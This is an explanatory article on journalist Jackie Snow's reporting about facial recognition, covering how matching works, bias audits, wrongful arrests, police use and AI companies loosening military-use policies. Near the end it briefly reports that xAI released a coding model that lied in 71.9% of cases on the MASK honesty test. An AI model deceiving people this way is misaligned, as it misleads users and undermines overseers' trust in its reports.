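# Jackie Snow's reporting on facial recognition and AI surveillance

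## Jackie Snow's career and how facial recognition works

Jackie Snow is a US-based journalist who has written about artificial intelligence for MIT Technology Review, Fast Company, the Wall Street Journal and Quartz. Snow's beat includes how police forces, armies and governments use AI. One such use is facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find out who someone is.

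Jackie Snow is easy to confuse with Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California who writes about the same technology. Jacob Snow wrote the July 2018 article on how Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. His ACLU biography also lists articles on Amazon's doorbells and on Clearview, a company that sells face searches. He came to the ACLU from the Federal Trade Commission.

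### Snow's working life

Snow has a bachelor's degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a master's from the journalism school of the City University of New York. *The Messenger hires Snow as AI/tech reporter* (Ahmed, 2023), an article for the trade site Talking Biz News, also lists an internship at The Atlantic and a job as a multimedia producer at John Jay College in New York. She may also have worked at Quartz early in her career. Quartz's author page *Jackie Snow, Gloria Dawson* collects photo round-ups and short articles about events of late 2012, but the joint byline doesn't show who did what.

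Ahmed dates Snow's freelance work from September 2014. That fits the record at WNYC, the New York public radio station, which lists Snow in seven items between October 2014 and September 2015. Most have little to do with AI and cover subjects such as would-be space tourists, online shopping and a teenager's view of phones. Snow also worked at Fast Company as an associate video producer at some point before joining MIT Technology Review. Alongside these jobs, Snow wrote freelance articles. Hakai Magazine's *Jackie Snow* lists ten pieces from 2015 to 2020, and Smart Cities Dive's *Jackie Snow* counts 95 articles on city technology, the latest from August 2017. One of the 95 covered an AI system that runs traffic lights in Pittsburgh.

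Snow probably became associate editor for artificial intelligence at MIT Technology Review soon after that. In *Jackie Snow*, the magazine's undated staff profile, Snow described the beat as "where AI is currently, where it's headed, and what's wrong with the hype", and promised stories without the word "Terminator".

In June 2023 Snow joined The Messenger, a news site, as its AI and technology reporter. The site closed in January 2024, and by that March SXSW's *Jackie Snow*, a page in the Austin festival's programme, billed Snow as a freelance journalist for the Wall Street Journal. QOSHE's *Jackie Snow*, an aggregator's list of columns, has dozens of Quartz pieces under Snow's name from January 2025 to about the start of July, on subjects including Davos, data centres and robotaxis, plus three pieces for Fast Company. In April 2025 Quartz's owner sold the site and let go all the remaining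 editorial staff except two editors, neither of them Snow, according to TheWrap's *Quartz Sold by G/O Media to 4th Owner Since 2018*. Snow's pieces kept appearing there for at least two months after the sale. It is unclear on what terms Snow worked for Quartz, or where Snow has worked since the summer of 2025.

On surveillance and military AI, the aggregator QOSHE credits Snow with Quartz's June 2025 article *How Big Tech learned to love America's military*, but the byline on the article itself would be stronger evidence. Snow's MIT Technology Review profile lists no articles, so it doesn't show who conducted the magazine's 2018 interviews with critics of biased algorithms.

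### The Google Photos error of 2015

One of the seven WNYC items, *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), is about AI going wrong. It accompanied an episode of *Note to Self*, a programme about technology. On Sunday 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, noticed that Google Photos had started sorting his pictures by what was in them. The software labelled his brother's graduation correctly, but it labelled a series of concert pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, "gorilla". Alciné told the programme that people had used such words to describe Black people since the days of slavery: "of all terms, of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up."

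The software behind the label was an image classifier. Engineers give such a program a fixed list of labels and train it on millions of example pictures. For each new picture, it computes a score for every label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The app then displays the most probable label. In an invented example, a dim concert photo might get 0.44 for "gorilla", 0.41 for "person" and 0.15 for everything else. The user would see only "gorilla" and couldn't tell that "person" had scored almost as high.

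Two features of how classifiers are trained could help explain why "gorilla" scored so high for a photo of two people. A classifier can learn only the distinctions that its examples show often enough. If few of the training pictures of people show dark skin, or show it in bad light, the program will be less reliable on such pictures. Standard training also treats all mistakes alike. It penalizes confusing a person with a gorilla no more than confusing a spaniel with a terrier, and doesn't account for the history that makes the first mistake a slur. It is hard to tell from outside Google how much each of these contributed to Alciné's case.

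Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique Google used here to train many-layered networks, was not optimistic about a fix. He told the programme's host, Manoush Zomorodi, that people would have to explain the machine's specific mistakes to it, with "thousands or millions of examples" to cover all the types of error. When Zomorodi asked whether companies should use the technique at all if it could offend people this badly, Bengio replied that the choice was theirs and that there would be mistakes. Users of Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had already complained that its software tagged people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms".

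Alciné complained on Twitter, and Google dealt with the label within 14 hours. Yonatan Zunger, then its chief architect of social products, promised more work on the underlying problem. More than two years later, the remedy turned out to be a block on the label itself, as New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018) recounted. Blocking the label was reasonable as an immediate response, but it is a weak lasting fix because it hides the insult without changing the classifier's scores. It also leaves photos of actual gorillas unlabelled.

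Snow's role in the episode is uncertain. WNYC says only that Snow "appears in" it, and the WNYC Studios credits list the host, Zomorodi, and the composers. Snow may have reported, produced or written some of it, but Zomorodi interviewed Bengio. The programme returned to Alciné's story in *AI Learns from Us. So It Learns Bias* (2017), which is not one of Snow's seven episodes.

The gorilla label was, strictly speaking, an image classification error rather than a facial recognition error. A classifier sorts pictures into categories, one of which is "person." WFAE's *Can Computer Programs Be Racist And Sexist?* (2016), in its account of the same incident, mentions a Google Photos feature that was closer to facial recognition and could group all the pictures of one particular friend. A list of labels doesn't work for that task, because the software has to tell apart people who weren't in its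 training data.

### From a photograph to a match

Facial recognition starts with a detection program, which scans the image for regions that look like faces and draws a box around each one. The program then locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and uses them to rotate and scale the face into a standard position. Detection fails more often for some people than for others, and when it fails, the process stops. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Massachusetts legislators that face analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, and that this experience led her to found the Algorithmic Justice League (Buolamwini, 2019).

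Next, a neural network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, commonly 128 or 512, which engineers call an embedding or a template. No single number corresponds to a feature such as the length of the nose. The list gets its meaning from training. In one common method, engineers give the network three photos at a time, two of the same person and one of someone else, and adjust it until the lists for the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third, by a set margin. After millions of rounds, the network tends to produce similar lists for photos of the same face, even if that face wasn't in the training data.

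Comparing two faces then comes down to comparing two lists. A usual measure is cosine similarity:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1. With lists of two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, which means they are very similar, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0. The score measures how alike two lists are, so 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the two photos show the same person. Engineers have to run tests to measure how often strangers score that high.

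In the last step, the software reports two faces as a match if their similarity score is above a set threshold. Two photos of one person almost never score exactly 1, because people age, turn their heads and stand in different light, and photos of different people sometimes score high. The two ranges of scores overlap, so any threshold produces some false matches (reported matches between two different people) and misses some true ones.

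### One face against one, or one against a million

How much an error rate matters depends on what the software is used for. Verification is a one-to-one check of whether a face matches a claimed identity, as when an owner unlocks a phone or a traveler uses a passport gate. Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown face in a gallery, the set of stored face images.

Suppose the threshold is set so that the software makes one false match per 100,000 comparisons. This is excellent for a phone, because a stranger who picks it up has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in. But if the same software searches a gallery of a million faces at the same threshold, it makes a million comparisons and returns about ten wrong candidates. Doubling the gallery doubles that number. If the person in the image is in the gallery, the search will probably return the right candidate as well, making about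 eleven in total. If not, all the candidates are wrong, and the output doesn't show which case applies.

Real searches can return hundreds of potential matches. An article in the AI Incident Database describes one such search in 2019, when New York police were looking for a man suspected of planting fake bombs. Officers picked one of the matches, a 26-year-old whom the department had arrested that March. They checked the surveillance pictures against his social media accounts before sending his name and photos to every officer in the city. Police arrested him late that night, and he pleaded not guilty.

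The obvious way to reduce the ten wrong candidates is to raise the threshold. Suppose police run 1,000 searches against the million-face gallery, and the person they want is in the gallery for 500 of them. The miss rates in this table are invented, since real ones depend on the software and the quality of the photos, but raising the threshold always trades fewer wrong candidates for more misses.

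| Threshold | False matches per comparison | True matches missed | Wrong candidates in 1,000 searches | People correctly found | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 490 | about 5% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | 5% | 1,000 | 475 | about 32% |
| High | 1 in 10 million | 15% | 100 | 425 | about 81% |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one removes 9,900 wrong candidates but loses 65 people whom the search would otherwise have found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how investigators use the results. A low threshold can work if they treat the candidates as weak leads and check each one properly. That checking is harder than it sounds, because the software has picked out the few strangers in a million who look most like the suspect.

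Live facial recognition, which runs identification continuously on camera feeds, multiplies the comparisons again. A shop that compares 1,000 visitors a day with a gallery of 1,000 suspected shoplifters makes a million comparisons daily. At one false match per 100,000 comparisons, staff would get about ten false alerts a day. If one real shoplifter a day also came in, ten out of eleven alerts would be false. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used the technology this way. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, bad matches led to confrontations with customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and to the search of an 11-year-old girl.

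As of March 2026, the federation also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that involved a mistaken facial recognition match. A stricter threshold might have prevented some of them. In at least one case, the police already had surveillance footage that could have exposed the error. It showed that a carjacking suspect was not pregnant, but they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours.

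## Biased algorithms and police facial recognition, 2017–2018, and what followed

Snow has a confirmed byline on two MIT Technology Review articles about biased algorithms from this period. Both are interviews with scholars who had just published a book, and neither is about facial recognition. The magazine also interviewed Timnit Gebru, co-author of the best-known study of bias in face software, and covered Amazon's sales to police, but no byline connects those pieces to Snow.

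### Interviews with three critics

In January 2018 Snow interviewed Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist and author of *Automating Inequality*, a book about the software American welfare agencies use. In Snow's summary, Eubanks argues that the moralistic view of poverty behind the poorhouses survives in today's automated tools, which can make it harder to get help and force people to hand over personal data. Eubanks told a New York radio station that month that such systems move human discretion from caseworkers to economists, data analysts and programmers rather than removing it. A bad rule in the software affects more people than an unfair caseworker does, because it applies to every applicant.

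Eubanks also suggested that designers ask whether a system gives poor and working people more control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at somebody else. The second question is also worth asking about police face searches, since a mugshot gallery contains only people the police have already arrested.

A month later Snow interviewed Safiya Umoja Noble, a communications professor at the University of Southern California. *Bias already exists in search engine results* (Snow, 2018) opens with Noble looking online for things her nieces might enjoy. She typed "black girls" into Google and got pages dominated by pornography. Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* argues that the web reflects the values of its builders, who are mostly white Western men. According to beSpacific's digest of the article, published under the same title, the conversation covered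 what is wrong with search, how Google could do better and how AI might make things worse. A result like Noble's can appear without any engineer intending it, because a ranking program that rewards links and clicks will favour whoever works hardest to rank for a phrase. Users can't see why those pages came first.

The Gebru interview, MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018), appeared between the two. Asked how a lack of diversity distorts computer vision, Gebru, then at Microsoft, said that researchers overlook problems that don't affect them. At a 2016 AI conference with an estimated 8,500 people, she had counted six who were Black. She advised collecting more varied data, labeling it by race, gender and age, and testing the finished model on each subgroup. But she warned that no data set can sample the whole world perfectly, and that nobody should be using machine learning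 yet for certain tasks. She also wanted companies to publish the recommended uses and known pitfalls of their data and models. The following month, Gebru and colleagues turned that idea into a proposal, *Datasheets for Datasets*. She later co-led Google's ethical AI team, and left in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google said she had resigned.

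MIT Technology Review had already written about bias in the courts. *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias* (2017) describes how Sarah Tan and colleagues studied two secret risk formulas, one that LendingClub used for loans and another, COMPAS, that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. For each, they trained one model to imitate the company's scores and a second on what had actually happened to the borrowers or defendants. If a variable matters a lot in the second model but not in the first, the company is probably ignoring it. LendingClub seemed to ignore the purpose of a loan, although small-business loans are much riskier than wedding loans. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but Tan's group found that it was probably biased for some racial and age groups. That can happen because other facts, such as a home address, correlate with race. The imitation models involved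 a good deal of guesswork, but outsiders have few better options when companies keep their formulas secret.

Police also used software to forecast where crimes would happen. Criminal Legal News describes the feedback loop that critics feared. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one twice as heavily and recorded twice as many offences there. The software sends more patrols to that neighbourhood, the officers record more offences, and the next forecast looks justified. Los Angeles dropped its forecasting program, PredPol, in spring 2020, and Santa Cruz banned the technology that June, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

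### Gender Shades

Gebru's study with Joy Buolamwini, *Gender Shades*, came out in February 2018. Existing collections of test photos consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so a program could do badly on dark-skinned people and still get a good overall score. The two researchers built a more balanced collection: 1,270 photos of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and then ran the photos through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Each program had to say whether the face was male or female. These are the shares it got wrong:

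| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Testing by subgroup was so revealing because Microsoft's overall error rate was only 6.3%. People usually quote error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, as in Halmi's interview with Gebru, *Role Models in AI*. These are the worst results for each group across all three programs, and they come from different companies.

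Halmi also calls the software "facial recognition AI", a common but misleading description. Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, which doesn't identify anyone, so their results don't imply that a police search would misidentify a third of dark-skinned women. The results did give good reason to suspect that facial recognition had similar problems, since companies train both kinds of software on collections of faces.

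In January 2019 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji published a second audit. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, that of Face++ to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon's Rekognition, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31% of them, a figure New Humanist also reported. Amazon objected, correctly, that gender classification is not facial recognition, but that didn't explain why Amazon did so much worse than Microsoft on the same task. In May Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to Congress. The companies named in the first study closed a lot of the original gap in about a year, which suggests that much of it came from neglect.

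### Amazon's sales to police

Amazon released Rekognition in 2016 and soon began marketing it to police. The ACLU obtained emails about those sales and published them in May 2018. Meyer (2018) reported in *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military* that Rekognition's customers included the city of Orlando and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, and that Amazon advertised the tool's ability to monitor "all faces in group photos, crowded events, and public places". According to the ACLU's *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, 35 organizations besides the ACLU's own offices signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling the tool to governments.

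Amazon replied that its customers had to obey the law and use its products responsibly. It added that agencies had used Rekognition to find abducted people and that amusement parks had used it to find lost children, according to Truthdig's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Fuels Privacy Fears*.

MIT Technology Review covered the dispute in a short item, *Amazon is selling face-recognition tech to police departments*. It argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology, leaving companies to set their own limits, and that a bad choice could anger even their own employees. Google was already facing employee anger over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

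### The test on Congress

The ACLU then ran its own test, which Jacob Snow (2018) described in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The group built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for every sitting member of the House and Senate. It left Rekognition on its default settings, with a similarity threshold of 80%. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members with people in the arrest photos.

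The ACLU's test falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, which is 5.2% of the people searched, or about one in 19. The error rate per comparison was far lower, at roughly one in 478,000, because the test compared each member with 25,000 mugshots, for about 13.4 million comparisons in total. The true number of false matches may be a little higher, since the ACLU counted members, and one member could have matched several mugshots. The 5.2% rate is the one that matters to a person in the photo. Washington County's gallery had about 300,000 mugshots, and at the ACLU's per-comparison rate, a search there would return 0.6 false matches on average.

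Nearly 40% of the falsely matched members were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress, so Rekognition falsely matched about 10% of members of colour and 4% of white members. These rates are rough because there were only 28 false matches, but luck alone would produce a gap this large only once or twice in a hundred tests. The arrest photos may have contributed to the gap. If Black people were overrepresented in them, Black members had more chances of a close resemblance, even if the software was equally accurate for everyone. Jacob Snow doesn't give the photos' racial make-up.

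Amazon responded that the ACLU had used the wrong confidence threshold. A spokesperson said that 80% was fine for photos of hot dogs or chairs, but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. A day later Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99%. He wrote that Amazon had repeated the search at that setting with a gallery of more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

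This reply is strong but limited. Zero errors in about 455 million comparisons suggests a true error rate below about one in 150 million, though Amazon used faces from an academic collection, not mugshots. Wood didn't say how many true matches the software misses at a 99% threshold. More awkwardly for Amazon, the Washington County sheriff's office told the news site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it didn't use a threshold and that its investigators looked at the candidates with the highest scores. Neither the ACLU's test, which used Rekognition's default settings, nor Amazon's, which used its recommended threshold, matched how this customer used the software.

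### Halts, bans and ways round them

Orlando gave up on Rekognition in July 2019, after two trials in which the city struggled to get the live version working. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use. It extended the halt before it was due to expire in June 2021. The ACLU of Washington welcomed the extension and asked for laws that would apply to every seller. Amazon's terms bar police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations but still allow searches for missing people.

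In May 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition, and nearly 20 other cities passed limits over the next few years. Oakland's council voted unanimously in January 2021 to ban biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

A city ban binds only that city's employees, so police can get around it by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had done this. San Francisco's requests produced no matches, but officers in Austin got results at least 13 times. Police can also buy a tool from a company called Veritone that follows people through video by their build, clothing, hair and bags. Most of these laws don't cover it because it doesn't use faces, although the effect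 on the person being followed is much the same.

### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists has counted at least nine wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. In one of the worst cases, police arrested Christopher Gatlin for a brutal assault after a face search returned him as a possible match. He spent 17 months in jail, and it took him two years to clear his name. The federation's count is a minimum because defendants don't always learn that a face search led the police to them. Nobody knows how many searches US police run, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the nine cases.

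Police departments usually say that a match is only a lead. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, explained why in June 2020. If officers used the software by itself, he said, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify", The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms* reported. The figure is his estimate, not a test result, but it is consistent with software that returns a long list of candidates for every search.

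Police often check a facial recognition match by putting the candidate's photo in a line-up and showing it to a witness. Since the software picks out lookalikes, an honest witness may well choose the same wrong person. The detective then seems to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance. Courts have no settled rule on whether a match can justify an arrest, according to The Nation. Detroit agreed to limits in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had arrested in front of his daughters. Police there can no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match plus a line-up that came straight from it.

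### Live recognition in New Orleans and an app for immigration officers

All of these cases began with a single image and a crime that had already happened. New Orleans police went on to use live facial recognition. A 2022 city ordinance let officers search for suspects in certain violent crimes, one image at a time. But the Washington Post reported in May 2025 that, from early 2023, officers also got automatic phone alerts from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 cameras that scanned passing faces for people on a watch list. The alerts played a part in at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended them in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they were legal, and that summer the city council considered an ordinance that would have allowed them.

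Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets officers use facial recognition on the street. It photographs a person's face and searches government databases for it. The news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using the app, and later reported that it searched about 200 million images. According to a government document the site published, people can't refuse a scan, and the photos stay on file for 15 years, even those of citizens. If the software made one false match per 100 million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would return two strangers on average.

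How officers use a match is therefore crucial. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that a match was a "definitive" finding of someone's status, and that officers could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. The position he described is close to the opposite of the rule police departments profess, that a match is "only a lead". In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for the same woman in Oregon.

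### The case for police use, and why accuracy doesn't settle it

Facial recognition helps police solve serious crimes. In June 2018, a month after the ACLU published Amazon's emails, a gunman killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland and wouldn't give his name. Police identified him by using facial recognition to search a state database. Supporters also point out that police often have to rely on a witness's memory instead, and that many innocent people have gone to prison because a witness was wrong.

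The software has also improved. Critics often cite a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory. An interviewer in WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* said it found Asian and African American faces up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified. That figure refers to false matches in verification by the worst of the 189 programs, and some of the best showed no measurable gap in identification even then. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system that London's Metropolitan Police uses and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the force's usual threshold. The force later reported that live facial recognition had helped it make 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts from about 3.1 million scanned faces.

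Eight of those ten alerts, however, were for Black people. The same laboratory also tested a different program, which British police use to search stored images. At a low match threshold, searches for people who weren't in the gallery produced a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. So police can avoid the large gaps of 2018, but only if they buy good software and set a high match threshold, and the public usually can't check the software or the setting.

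The 2018 letter to Amazon also raised an objection that even perfect software wouldn't answer. Truthdig reported that the groups wrote that nobody should have to put up with government surveillance just to go for a walk. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, want a complete ban for this reason. In Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*, Hartzog argues that faces are hard to hide and easy to capture from far away, and that governments already hold named photos of law-abiding people, such as driving licence photos. New Humanist cites a Georgetown University estimate that about 117 million American adults were in networks that police could search. On this view, better accuracy makes the problem worse, because a system that never errs can record everyone who attends a protest or visits a clinic.

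The usual response is to propose rules instead of a ban. Police would need a warrant, could search only for suspects in a list of serious crimes, and could not scan live video without special permission. These rules would still allow searches like the one in Maryland and would prevent most of what Hartzog and Selinger fear. This position is reasonable, but it depends on police following the rules when a more powerful tool is available. New Orleans had roughly these rules, and its officers still received live alerts for about two years.

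## Reporting since 2019 on companies' limits on military and surveillance work

Amazon halted police use of Rekognition in 2020, though no law required it to. Many of the limits on military and police use of commercial AI are also voluntary. They come from a company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its AI, and the company can change them at any time. Snow has few confirmed articles on government AI since 2019. The two most relevant, both from 2025, are about companies loosening such policies and other safety promises.

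Snow's earlier Wall Street Journal article *Cities Take the Lead in Setting Rules Around How AI Is Used*, probably from 2022, covered rules that governments set for themselves. Amsterdam and Helsinki had built public websites listing the algorithms each city used. An entry gives the data behind the algorithm, how officials use the results, who oversees it and how the city checks it for bias. Each city had six entries at the time. Amsterdam's included parking control and rubbish complaints, and the city was aiming for 50 to 100 entries. Linda van de Fliert, an adviser at the city's technology office, told Snow that Amsterdam wanted to show "that it is possible to be transparent". However, a register like this depends on what the city chooses to list, and a parking system is much easier to publish than a police face search.

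### Snow's 2025 article on the Pentagon

In *How Big Tech learned to love America's military*, published by Quartz on 20 June 2025, Snow argued that since Donald Trump's election victory, technology companies had abandoned years of restrictions on military work to win Pentagon contracts. QOSHE lists a piece by Snow on virtual reality headsets for soldiers, dated 23 June.

Snow cited a $200 million defence contract that OpenAI had just signed. Meta and Anduril, a weapons start-up, were building augmented reality headsets for soldiers that would run on Llama, Meta's AI model. The Army was also making four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, and Kevin Weil and Bob McGrew of OpenAI. Each would advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. They would not work on projects involving their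 own employers, but Snow pointed out that they would have a say in strategy while their companies competed for contracts. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the office that independently tests weapons from 94 people to 45.

Most of this is accurate. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) names the same four officers, but McGrew had left OpenAI in 2024, so KQED's description of the group as "current and former executives" is more accurate.

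Snow's explanation is weaker than the reporting. The article says that consumer revenue can't cover the cost of AI and that military work may be essential for many companies' survival. That can't explain Google or Meta, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and Meta made about $62 billion. OpenAI does lose money, but its contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue it was reporting that month. Snow also wrote that every ChatGPT query "potentially trains military targeting algorithms", but the article gives no evidence that anyone's chats have been used this way.

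Trump's victory probably sped up a change that was already under way, since OpenAI and Meta both changed their rules before he won. An investor told Fortune (2024) that attitudes began to shift around 2022, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay presenting defence work as support for the national interest. Venture investment in defence companies then rose by a third in one year, to $31 billion, according to McKinsey figures in San Jose Inside's *The Militarization of Silicon Valley*. Defence companies also lobbied. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes a 7,000-word document in which Anduril urged the Pentagon to buy technology the way private industry does.

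### Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google is the best example of the reversal Snow described. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used image recognition to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video so that analysts didn't have to watch every hour of it. Google supplied some of the software. By Snow's count, almost 5,000 Google employees signed petitions against the contract after finding out about it, and dozens resigned. In May 2018, Gizmodo reported about a dozen resignations.

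In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published a set of AI principles. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". The surveillance entry was vague because Google didn't say which norms it meant.

Google said in the document setting out its principles that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. In December 2022, it and three other companies won shares of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Snow's account, in which employees kept the big companies away from the military for years, is therefore too simple. The protest also didn't stop Maven, because Palantir took over much of the work.

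Google deleted the whole list of excluded applications in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. The Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. Human Rights Watch said the change showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law, which is hard to dispute on the evidence of the past seven years. Google signed a new deal with the Pentagon in spring 2026, which surprised and enraged some employees, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

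### What OpenAI and Meta changed

Snow wrote that OpenAI and others had "explicitly reversed previous bans on military applications". The companies' own documents show a more limited change in two of the three cases.

| Company and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans using its service to "develop or use weapons", with no general ban on military use |
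| Meta, November 2024 | Banned using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same wording for the public, but US national security agencies and their contractors may use it |
| Google, February 2025 | Would not pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No excluded applications; promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

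OpenAI's new wording lets armies use its software for many tasks besides firing weapons, such as logistics, translation, cyber defence and summarizing intelligence. It is unclear whether a summary that helps someone choose a target counts as using a weapon, and OpenAI makes that decision. The company said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. Critics replied that "harm" is a much looser test than "military". Fortune says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has removed any commitment to restrictions on defence work, but this is an overstatement because OpenAI kept the weapons clause.

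Meta kept its public ban on military use of Llama but exempted American contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that it was in the interest of America and its allies for American open models to do better than China's. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older version of Llama for military use. Meta called that use unauthorized but had little power to prevent it, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers. Before the exemption, American contractors were the companies most likely to obey the ban.

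### The watchdog that counts policy changes

Snow's article *This watchdog is tracking how AI firms are quietly backing off their safety pledges* appeared in Fast Company on 26 March 2025, according to QOSHE. The watchdog is almost certainly the Midas Project, a small non-profit. Snow cited it again in June for its count of about 30 significant changes to AI companies' ethical guidelines since 2023.

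The Midas Project launched in 2024 with a public campaign against Cognition, a start-up that makes coding agents and had published almost nothing about safety. It then began checking whether companies kept their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had pledged to publish policies for handling severe AI risks. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reprints the group's February 2025 assessment, which credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons. But Tyler Johnston, the group's director, said it was time for every signatory "to follow through".

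This kind of checking works best when a company has committed itself to a number. For example, Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. A usage policy is harder to check from outside, because only the company and its customers know what the customers do. The watchdog's work has also drawn attention from the companies it checks. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group, and Johnston discussed the subpoena on the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

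The count of 30 changes mixes different kinds of promise. Snow includes OpenAI's decision to drop "impact-driven" from its values and add "AGI focus", meaning a focus on building AI as capable as people at most work. Those values described company culture and did not restrict any customer. She also writes that Google would follow its safety framework only if competitors adopted similar measures, but Google wrote that its adoption of the measures may depend on this. Neither change has much to do with weapons or surveillance.

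Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the largest AI developers still loosening their safety promises. The highest grade it gave was a C+, to Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that Anthropic removed a core safety commitment but also refused to give the Pentagon what it wanted.

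### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) says the military has used Claude in bombing Iran. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited uses including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software rather than a person picks and attacks targets.

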